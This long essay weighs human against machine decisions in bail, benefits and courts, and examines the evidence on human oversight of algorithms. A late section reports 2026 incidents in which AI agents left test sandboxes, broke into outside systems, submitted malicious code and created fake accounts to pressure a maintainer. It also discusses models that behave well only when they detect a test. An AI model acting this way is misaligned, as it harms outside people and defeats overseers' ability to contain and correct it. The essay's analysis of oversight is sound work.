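Programs can also reduce bias. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), Sunstein reports that, compared with algorithms, judges deciding on bail give too much weight to the present charge ("Current Offense Bias") and to the defendant's face ("Mugshot Bias"). He acknowledges that a program can also learn to discriminate from its data. His claim that algorithms eliminate noise is true of a fixed formula, but a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs unless its operators prevent this.

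The argument from noise appeals to fairness as well as accuracy. A robber sentenced to seven years can complain that another judge in the same courthouse gave someone three years for the same crime. Even someone who doubts that there is a correct sentence for robbery can see the force of this complaint.

### Huq's search for a right to a human decision

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago looked for a justification for such a right and found none that worked in general. Because of the title, writers sometimes mistakenly cite him as a supporter of the right.

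People choose a program's goals and the data it learns from, so every automated decision already has some human input. Huq therefore concludes that a right to a human decision must require a person to consider the case after the program has classified someone. He tests this idea on a case that the writer Cathy O'Neil describes. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it.

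**Accuracy.** Under American law, people are entitled to a system that keeps errors to an acceptable level, not to a correct decision. Huq finds that programs often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. One study of domestic violence cases estimated that using a program's forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%.

One argument for human decision-makers is that people may want to take part in decisions about themselves even if doing so doesn't change the result. Huq replies that American law protects a defendant's choice of lawyer more than any personal role in the trial. He also denies that a human decision-maker always shows more respect than a machine. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger briefly review her failings, and may prefer a machine that does not judge her. He suspects that the demand for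 a human is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which later generations may not share.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that officials treat people with dignity, but it does little to rebut the view that the state's authority over citizens depends on citizens taking part as equals. Huq says in a footnote that he does not find that view compelling but is not sure he has a complete response to it. The arguments from self-rule and answerability are closely related to that view, so he leaves the most serious opponents of machine judgment largely unanswered.

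Mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it, and Huq concludes that it cannot support a right to a human decision-maker. Mercy might still be a reason for a state to keep human judges.

**Giving reasons to the decision-maker.** Taylor had information that the program lacked. But if everyone a program rejects can appeal to a person, undeserving applicants will appeal too. Huq calls these applicants the Elizabeth Taylors. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. If a human reviewer approves 40 of those 50 but also approves 60 people who don't qualify, the number of errors rises from 50 to 70. Huq cites evidence that officials usually reduce accuracy when they override risk scores, and he would rather spend the money for appeals on improving the program.

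One could reply, often correctly, that refusing a home to someone in need is worse than granting one to someone who falls just outside the rules. But where homes are scarce, giving one to someone like Elizabeth may mean that someone like Catherine does not get one. A better reply is that repairing the database for future applicants would not house Taylor, who needed a quick way to correct her record. But a program could now ask her for the evidence and check it, so the correction need not depend on a human decision.

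**Receiving reasons.** The state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Huq argues that when reasons are owed, a program's designers have supplied them in advance. But those reasons may justify the system without explaining why it decided against a particular person, which was Tasioulas's complaint.

**Treatment as an individual.** Suppose a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen is green, the owner was unlucky, but something has gone wrong with the friend's eyesight. Her belief, unlike the owner's, depends on the screen's actual color. Huq accepts that this difference matters when a court assigns blame for a past act, because punishment deters people from crime only if it depends on what they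 did. But he says the state mostly uses programs to make predictions, and statistics are a proper basis for those. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest, not the defendant's. But a man convicted because most people like him are guilty has a complaint of his own, even if he is guilty.

**Effects on society.** Automation may concentrate power in governments and large companies, or stop judges from developing the law. Huq takes these dangers seriously but thinks individuals, each deciding separately whether to use a right to a human decision, are badly placed to prevent them.

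He also argues that the state should not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where a decision calls for ethical judgment, which he thinks rules out much of what courts do in civil and criminal trials. His argument therefore applies mainly to bail, welfare and similar decisions made in large numbers. He was writing about predictive programs. Language models can now take on tasks that involve no single measurable quantity, but whether anyone should trust their ethical judgment is a separate question.

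### A well-calibrated machine

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a program is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 defendants a 20% chance of missing court. It is calibrated for that group if about 200 of them do, but it has underestimated the risk if 350 do.

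An average can hide errors, though. Suppose 500 of these defendants live near the courthouse and 500 live far away, and that 50 of the nearby group and 150 of the distant group miss court. The total is 200, as predicted, but the true risk was 10% for the nearby group and 30% for the distant one. Defendants who live nearby look twice as risky as they are, and some may go to jail because of it.

Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. He wants programs that avoid flawed data, meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and respect privacy, equality and due process. The right he proposes would let people challenge a bad system but would not entitle them to have a person decide their case.

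Courts would need some way to enforce a rule that decision-makers be chosen by results. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that courts should defer to an agency if it has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could cover thousands of decisions. American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI that could be audited, 445 of them "high-impact".

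### From better decisions to a duty to automate

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reads Huq as defending a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he predicts that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He notes that eBay settles some disputes automatically, and that customers who use the system are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. He does not want governments to automate everything, and *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) advises officials to ask in each case whether a program would demonstrably improve on the people now doing the job.

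Orly Lobel of the University of San Diego goes further in *Automation Rights* (2024), arguing that where AI outperforms people, the public should have a right to demand it and institutions a duty to use it. In her view, the law should sometimes even forbid human intervention. She points out that international rules let aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot, on the grounds that the instruments are more reliable than the pilots. She accuses lawmakers of a double standard because they examine machines' failures in detail but seldom ask how often people fail at the same task.

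Lobel wants to compare people and machines in six respects: present performance, the number of people each can serve, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and legal liability. This list is sensible for choosing between a pilot and an autopilot. But it leaves out whether it matters that a judge is a person, so using it to choose between a judge and a program decides that question in advance.

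Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, also wants to move on from the right to a human decision, but not necessarily because he cares only about results. His *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) considers the reasons given for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect human agency before, after and above the loop, as well as within it. In a workplace, for example, staff might help choose the software that will manage them, have a way to contest its decisions, and rely on a regulator to oversee the whole system. In the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that the UK lost its general right to a human decision in January 2026, making such alternatives urgent there. Huq could welcome them if they improved decisions, while someone who values human agency for its own sake could welcome them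 regardless.

### Who pays for human judges

These proposals rest on a moral argument about who is harmed by preferring human decision-makers. When a human tribunal makes more mistakes in benefits appeals than a program would, keeping the tribunal harms the claimants it wrongly turns down. They did not agree to this, and most will never know it happened. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people decide where to dig. Crews then found far fewer defective pipes, and families whose pipes they missed were left with them.

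Delay harms even the people who eventually win. Malaysia Sun's *UK could take 300 years to clear court backlog* (27 June 2026) cites Ministry of Justice figures of 80,061 cases waiting in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, and 370,722 in the magistrates' courts. The Crown Court backlog had grown by 5% in a year and the magistrates' backlog by 11%. About 6,000 of the Crown Court cases had waited more than two years. An innocent defendant may spend that time in jail, and a victim may be unable to put the crime behind her until the case ends.

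The government had planned to save time by having judges try some of these cases without juries, but by October it had abandoned the plan. Lithgow (2026), in *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*, reports that the Justice Secretary said the plan was dropped because the legislation would have been "complicated to implement" and would have slowed down the other reforms.

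Replacing the judges with machines would not have cleared this backlog either. A criminal trial also needs lawyers, witnesses and a courtroom, and a government that wants shorter queues can pay for more judges. Delay is a much stronger argument for machines in appeals that officials decide on paper, where a program could do nearly all the work. A disabled man who waits two years for a tribunal to restore his benefits goes without both his money and a hearing, and anyone who wants a person to decide his appeal out of respect for him has to weigh that wait too.

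### Disagreement about what a good result is

Critics object that choosing decision-makers by their results is useful only if people agree on which results are best. Volokh denies that he assumes they agree. His method is utilitarian in that it selects the judge who produces the results people want, but the panel members need not be utilitarians. A panel of Kantians can choose the program whose rulings best fit Kant's ethics, much as a philosophy department might use practical methods to hire the best Kantians.

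This answers the charge that Volokh has assumed a utilitarian theory of justice without saying so, but somebody still has to choose the panel. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the federal judges did roughly the reverse. A panel of strict legalists might pass GPT-4o and fail the judges, and a panel that valued sympathy might do the opposite. Societies already have this problem when they appoint human judges, as Volokh can reply, but a country with a thousand judges can appoint people of many different views, whereas a single program would apply one panel's choice in every court.

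Disagreement also arises over things that anyone can count. Suppose a bail program labels defendants high risk or low risk. In two districts, half of those it calls high risk miss court and a tenth of those it calls low risk do, so the labels mean the same thing in both places:

| District | High risk | Low risk | Would attend court | Would attend, but labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 60 | 40 | 66 | 30 (45%) |
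| West | 20 | 80 | 82 | 10 (12%) |

A reliable defendant in East, whether innocent or guilty, is nearly four times as likely as one in West to be labelled high risk. Officials could equalise these rates by using different cut-offs in the two districts, but the labels would then mean different things. Huq notes that the usual measures of false positives cannot all be made equal at once. Collecting more data will not settle which kind of equality matters most. A human magistrate faces the same choice, often without noticing it. The program has the advantage that a legislature can see the choice and make it openly. Under the results-based position, people must therefore still choose the goals, as Moor accepted.

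Volokh's panel cannot settle every disagreement this way. The organisers hide who wrote each opinion so that the readers will consider only the text. If the Kantians on the panel think a tenant is owed a judge who can take responsibility for evicting her, they cannot learn from the text whether she had one. A blind test is a fair way to compare opinions, but anyone who uses it to decide who should judge is assuming that the judge's identity does not matter.

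## Defences of human oversight that rest on its results

Someone who chooses decision-makers by results alone can still want people to supervise machines. Huq and Volokh compare a program with the people it would replace, but a government can also put people in charge of the program, and the combination might do better than either alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which draws on fields from law to psychology, argues that oversight works only if the machine's errors are detectable, the overseers can identify them, and their interventions are effective. For example, a caseworker who spots every wrongful refusal of a payment but cannot reverse any of them does not improve the results.

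People can oversee a machine in individual cases or across the whole system. A judge oversees a program in a single case when she reads its recommendation about a defendant and then decides the case herself. An auditor who searches thousands of rulings for patterns, and can have the program withdrawn, oversees the system without deciding any case. Debates about keeping "a human in the loop" often fail to distinguish these two kinds of oversight, but most reasons based on results support one much better than the other.

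### Errors the machine has no means of noticing

In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program, which produced readable rules, rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Asthmatics in the records did die less often than average, but this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the treatment that was keeping their death rate low. The most accurate program was a neural network, which might have learned the same pattern or others like it, but nobody could read what it had learned. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that the researchers therefore judged the network too risky to use on patients.

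Finding the problem took somebody who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. More testing on records from the same hospitals would not have exposed it, because the asthmatics in those records did survive. The researchers found the flaw by inspecting a program before any hospital relied on it, so a single discovery protected every later patient, although the example is often used to argue that a doctor should approve every decision. The argument for human oversight also weakens as machines acquire the missing knowledge. A current language model could explain what is wrong with the asthma rule, if only because the example is famous.

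An overseer can also spoil decisions that were right. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the overseer wrongly changes. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose an overseer corrects half of a machine's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions. If the machine errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, the overseer corrects 50 errors and introduces 18. If a better machine errs in only 10, the same overseer corrects 5 and introduces about 20, so the oversight now does more harm than good. An agency could check for this by letting overseers change the machine's decisions in a random half of cases and comparing the results with the other half. It should also weigh errors by how much harm they do, since preventing one fatal discharge may justify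 many unnecessary nights in hospital.

### Judges who override risk scores

Researchers have studied this most closely in bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on predictive programs that advise judges about bail, sentencing and parole. In their account, a program works from recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. A judge also learns unrecorded facts, such as a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo, but may react to noise too, including the defendant's manner and the judge's own tiredness. Adding a judge to the program improves predictions only if the unrecorded facts help more than the noise hurts.

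They conclude that the programs have so far had modest effects at most on what judges decide, partly because judges often override them. They found no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores, and in Virginia the recommendations' influence declined over time. But their evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States, and most of the tools are simple points systems built with old statistical methods. It is therefore weak evidence of how judges would respond to several pages of fluent argument from a language model.

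In the only randomised field trial, a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score and recommendation in a random selection of cases before deciding whether to demand cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases where it was hidden and about 75% where it was shown, and that showing it did not reduce the judge's mistakes. The score alone would have done worse than the judge, as would a language model of that period. This is the best evidence that a human decision in each case can improve on a machine's.

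*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), an earlier study, points the other way. It examined a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reached judges more or less at random. Between 2016 and 2020, judges there overrode 12% of the program's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Angelova and colleagues estimated how many released defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the program had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate as each judge. The judges' overrides raised the rate of such misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the program, and nearly seven in ten would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

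The two results are compatible. In the Wisconsin cases that the judge decided without the tool, the tool recommended cash bail in 36.5% and the judge demanded it in 25.2%. The study counted every needless demand for bail as a mistake, so a strict tool was bound to score badly. Angelova and colleagues designed their comparison to remove differences in strictness and measure only skill at identifying risky defendants. Judges may therefore be worse than programs at ranking defendants by risk and still be right to reject the strictness built into a program. But the level of strictness is a policy, which a legislature or court could correct once for everybody without a judge overriding the tool case by case.

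One in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the program. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. If results are all that matter, a court should let the best judges override the program and stop the rest from doing so.

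### Teams compared with the better of the two alone

Experiments outside the courts give a broader picture. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments in which people worked with generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

g = (team's average − comparison's average) ÷ standard deviation

Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the team did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human audits were small, so the data probably contain some mistakes. The experiments also varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any one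 workplace.

The same researchers had found this pattern before, mostly with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, in which teams trailed the better partner by 0.23. It mattered a great deal which partner was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the team beat both of them, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. One experiment that they discuss used the same set-up for different tasks:

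| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it override the machine at the wrong moments.

Some evidence is less discouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves gained 24 percentage points on average from working with GPT-4o, and together they outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the result may not hold for the models of late 2026 if a person's contribution depends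 on how much better the AI performs than the person.

Training could also make overseers better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that teams did somewhat better when people learned afterwards whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with better teamwork when people also received this feedback, and with worse teamwork when they did not. A court could easily tell judges which released defendants had missed a hearing, but never which jailed defendants would have turned up, so overly harsh judges would learn much less from their mistakes than overly lenient ones.

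Overseers may also stop paying attention when a machine rarely errs. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, and concluded that getting the best joint results may require a lower-quality AI. Overseers who do check the work can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. They ran tests and inspected the output, but not in ways that would have exposed a silent defect, and they were just as confident on tasks where they missed more. Such studies are still scarce, and most research on oversight is conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

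Doctors have begun to confront the same possibility. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that AI assists physicians and does not replace them. But a JAMA article, as summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), warns that a physician's supervision may sometimes make decisions less accurate. If so, the argument for a human check stops applying to each task once machines are clearly better at it. Showing this for a given task requires testing the machine alone, people alone and both together on the same cases, and few of the pooled studies tested the machine alone.

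Dividing the work may be better than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and machines handled different parts of a task, though this was a correlation. In a benefits appeal, the program might apply the rules while a person draws out the claimant's story, as the Texas magistrate did with the defendant who had missed court because he was in custody.

### One flaw in every case

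Judges have different faults, so a defendant who appeals may well reach a judge who doesn't share the first one's, whereas a program repeats the same fault in every case. In October 2013, for example, Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to handle unemployment claims. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that it tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent by 2015, and that roughly 85% of those accusations, about 34,000, were false. State law imposed heavy penalties for fraud, and the agency's revenue from them rose from $3 million to $69 million.

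Officials who worked with MiDAS did far better than the system alone, but about 44% of their fraud findings were still false. Having a human decide each case would have spared many claimants, but thousands of others would still have been falsely accused. The essay therefore recommends compulsory audits of the whole system that also examine who is harmed by its errors, because individual appeals come mostly from people with the money and knowledge to bring them. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, adds that an agency with enough staff to review every decision properly would not have needed to automate.

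Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) gives the fullest critique of case-by-case review. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, and found three approaches. Some policies restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a rule an agency can satisfy with a nominal human signature. Some left the final decision to an official's discretion. The most demanding called for "meaningful" oversight by officials who can override the program, understand it and consider other information. Green argued that the research of the time supported none of these approaches. People followed bad advice and rejected good advice, and explanations often made them trust a program more even when it was wrong. London police officers using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct at three times the true rate.

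Green also argued that the policies do harm by reassuring the public about programs that should not be in use, and by shifting the blame for a bad program from the agency that bought it to the official who failed to correct it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replied that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and that it must be good enough to justify that influence.

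The 2026 review of judicial decisions qualifies this critique, since judges seem to defer to risk scores much less than police officers deferred to facial recognition. But the main point still holds, because frequent overrides are a safeguard only if they improve decisions. Green would require agencies to justify a program in writing, with evidence that any human checks work, and to obtain public approval before using it. This proposal should also be backed by evidence that it works. In the case of MiDAS, for which Michigan signed a multimillion-dollar contract, a trial on a few hundred claims, checked by hand, would very likely have revealed the flaw, but it is not obvious that a public hearing would have.

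Human auditors would become unnecessary if an independent program could find repeated flaws as reliably as they do. An agency could test this by planting flaws in a copy of its system and timing how long human auditors and the program each took to find them. The flaws would have to be varied, because programs from different developers may miss the same ones.

### Officials who can refuse

A ruler who wants to punish opponents needs police officers to arrest them, prosecutors to charge them, and judges or juries to convict them. Any of these people may refuse, resign or tell a newspaper. In 1670, for example, a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn of unlawful assembly for preaching in the street, even after the court locked the jurors up without food. Software that replaces these people will carry out the orders of whoever controls its settings, so the ruler will need far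 fewer people to cooperate.

Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, believes that programs can already make bail fairer but fears the effects of replacing judges with them. Winter argues that artificial judges would have less democratic legitimacy than human ones, so legislatures would feel entitled to give them narrower instructions. Voters would also blame the legislature for unpopular rulings, which would put pressure on even parties that believed in independent courts to tighten control. Winter also discusses a related argument by the legal scholar Michaels that, without human judges, fewer lawyers and law professors would follow the law closely enough to protest when officials abuse it. Winter replies that public attention might shift usefully from sensational cases to the laws themselves.

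Human officials do not always resist. Judges in many dictatorships have convicted whomever the government wanted convicted. Whether officials resist may also depend on who will take the blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received a program's recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, perhaps because judges could point to it if a released defendant committed a crime. A program that recommended harshness might protect harsh judges from blame in the same way.

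Dispersing power is one of the few results-based reasons to have humans decide individual cases, because a government can replace a handful of auditors overseeing a machine much more easily than a thousand judges. It does not require a human judge in every case. If human judges heard a random tenth of political prosecutions, a government could not count on convictions. This reason would no longer apply if control over the machine were so divided that nobody could misuse it. Developers might also train a machine to refuse unlawful orders, but anyone able to retrain it could remove the refusal. A state could test these safeguards by hiring people to play a corrupt minister and try to make an illegal change to the machine. But a test in quiet times would be weak evidence of how the safeguards would work in a crisis, when the minister might be able to dismiss the people guarding the machine.

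### Skill and the law's moral learning

Overseers can correct a machine only while they remain good at the work. A judge who approves a program's drafts for ten years gets little practice in writing judgments, and eventually no judge may be left who has ever written one unaided. People who have never done a task also underestimate how hard it is to check. Pilots keep up their skills by sometimes flying by hand, and judges could similarly decide a share of cases before seeing the program's answer. This reason for human oversight would stop applying only if nobody needed the skill, either to check the machine or to take over if it failed.

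In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026), the Delft philosopher Janna van Grunsven turns to a different ability, arguing that people can learn to see others more justly. The parent of an autistic child, for example, may gradually come to understand expressions that once seemed meaningless. In her view, modern law at its best helps a whole society to do this. Statutes such as the Americans with Disabilities Act change how people see one another, and meeting a particular defendant can lead a judge to doubt a generalisation built into the law.

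She fears that machines trained on past rulings would preserve the attitudes behind those rulings. Human judges change their minds as they grow older, and new generations replace them, so courts revise their values without anyone having to plan it. Engineers could update the machines, but somebody would have to decide on the new values. She also worries that law schools will teach students to use legal AI at the expense of learning to attend to people.

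Human judges are uneven moral learners. Van Grunsven acknowledges that employers won 92% of court cases in the first decade of the disability act. A machine that applied the statute faithfully might have advanced its purpose faster. A language model also doesn't have to repeat the majority view in its training data, since it can set out the case for overturning a precedent. It is less clear whether it would recognise an injustice that hardly anyone had yet described as one.

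Researchers could test whether a model can make moral progress by training it only on texts written before 1950 and asking it to decide later civil rights cases. Success would be impressive, but it would show only that the model could make progress that people have already made and can therefore recognise. Nobody can yet check a model's decisions against the next century's reforms. This is a reason for caution about removing people from judging altogether, though it hardly requires them to decide every minor case, such as an appeal against a parking fine. Judges who heard a varied sample of cases, and could overrule the model's precedents, might learn as much as judges who heard them all.

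### Systems with aims of their own

The arguments so far concern machines that do their assigned work badly, or do it well for people with bad aims. AI-safety researchers are also concerned about misalignment, in which a system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. Ordinary errors become less likely as a machine becomes more capable, but a misaligned system becomes more dangerous because it is better at getting what it pursues. The main purpose of human oversight is then to notice such behaviour and stop the system before it does serious damage.

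In 2026 several developers disclosed incidents that made this risk less hypothetical. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour.

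A separate incident gives some reason to doubt that a false belief about being in a simulation explains all this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that, during one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often.

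These incidents show why people need to be able to contain and stop AI systems. They also show people failing to do so, since they misconfigured the tests and took days to notice an escape. Having a person approve each decision would have been a poor remedy, because an agent can take thousands of steps an hour. Isolation from the internet, automatic alarms and a reliable way to shut the system down would have helped more, with people responsible for all three.

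Politicians have drawn broader conclusions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records that in January 2026 Lord Fairfax cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous AI that might "evade human oversight and control". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

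One test of whether a defence of human oversight rests on results alone is whether its reasons would still hold if an uncontrolled machine were proved safe. Those of the American congressman Ted Lieu would not. He compares a shutdown switch for AI with product recalls and car brakes, which are needed only because products can be defective and cars can crash. Senator Bernie Sanders gives reasons of both kinds. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he argued that companies are losing control of a dangerous technology, but also that the world's people "must determine that future". Proof of safety would address the first concern but not the second, because a benevolent machine could still decide humanity's future for it. The declaration that conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups issued in March, which AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite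 to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes, is also mixed. Its themes include corporate accountability and "human agency and liberty", and many people value agency for its own sake.

Burnham's warning about self-improving AI is about results, but no prediction of results could support the word "always". Someone who wants human control only because machines might go wrong should be willing to give it up once they will not. Burnham may think that control matters in itself. Or "always" may express a rule that is worth keeping for its results, even if an exception might someday turn out well, because the company or machine asking for the exception would be the one to benefit.

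It would be unusually hard to verify that this reason for oversight had lapsed. An ordinary program that performs well on a fair sample of cases will probably perform well on similar ones, but a misaligned system might behave well only when it detected that it was being tested. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but their output also identified the scenario as a test more often, so the improvement is hard to interpret. Convincing evidence would have to include either a reliable way to inspect a model's goals or a long record of good conduct when it had every opportunity to do harm and no sign that anyone was watching. Until researchers have one or the other, the possible damage from an uncontrolled system justifies keeping the means to stop it, even if that makes decisions somewhat slower and less accurate.

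Humans can keep control in this sense while machines make many of the judgments. A government could keep the power to shut down its benefits software at any moment even if no one ever read a claimant's file. The demand for control also leaves open which humans should have it. One minister with sole command of every court's software would satisfy the demand, but this would be a concentration of power that having many independent judges prevents.

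## What people prefer, and what their preferences show

Most people can say whether they would rather face a judge or a program, though few defendants have a theory of self-rule or dignity. Some philosophers treat a preference for the judge as evidence that human judgment has value beyond its results. It is good evidence only if people still prefer the judge when they believe the program decides equally well, because otherwise they may just want fewer mistakes.

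### Being heard

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge a process separately from its result. One of them, Tom Tyler, interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. Their view of the law's legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. People want a chance to tell their side and to be treated neutrally and respectfully. Those who think they were treated this way are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them.

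A 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether being heard matters to people apart from influencing the result. The experimenter set students a target for how much work to complete. Some could give their opinion before the target was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke too late to change the target still thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did, though less fair than those who spoke in time did.

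Lind and Tyler explained such findings by arguing that people see a hearing as a sign of their standing, because an authority that listens to someone treats that person as a valued member of the group. If they are right, a hearing before a machine should do little for anybody, because a machine belongs to no group and cannot value anyone.

### The price of a human surgeon

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies of online participants from the United States and Canada. In one, 240 people rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a state committee or a supercomputer to decide on parole. The committee averaged 3.42 and the computer 1.80, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. But participants knew nothing about how well either decided,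 so they may have expected the computer to decide badly.

Other studies used a story about Jason, a boy who has been hit by a car and is probably paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Even when participants read that the operation went ahead and Jason recovered, they found it more acceptable for a doctor to have made the decision than for a computer, by 0.62 standard deviations. However, one good result does not show that a decision-maker is reliable, since a reckless one can be lucky.

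In the most useful study, participants saw success rates for a doctor and a computer and chose which should decide about Jason. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% of a second group chose it. These results roughly indicate how strong the preference for the doctor is. Nearly everyone wanted him when the rates were equal, but most would not accept 20 more bad decisions in every 100 to keep him. About 28% apparently would, if they believed the figures. The 93% who chose the doctor at equal rates may have preferred him only slightly, because they had no difference in success rates to weigh against that preference.

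People also seem to use success rates only when they see two side by side. When 409 other participants each rated only one decision-maker, the success rate made no detectable difference to their ratings, although everyone had read that doctors average 75%. The doctor's ratings were still about 0.4 standard deviations higher.

Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. A computer that spoke expressively and described its emotions was no more acceptable to participants, but they hardly believed it had emotions. Language models have changed this belief less than one might expect. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated ChatGPT as no more able to feel pleasure and pain than a rock.

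### John Smith's day in court

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans about a man who is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, refused bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm makes the decision, and both are described as highly competent. In some versions the man has a hearing, and in some the reasoning follows a flowchart that anyone could check. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case.

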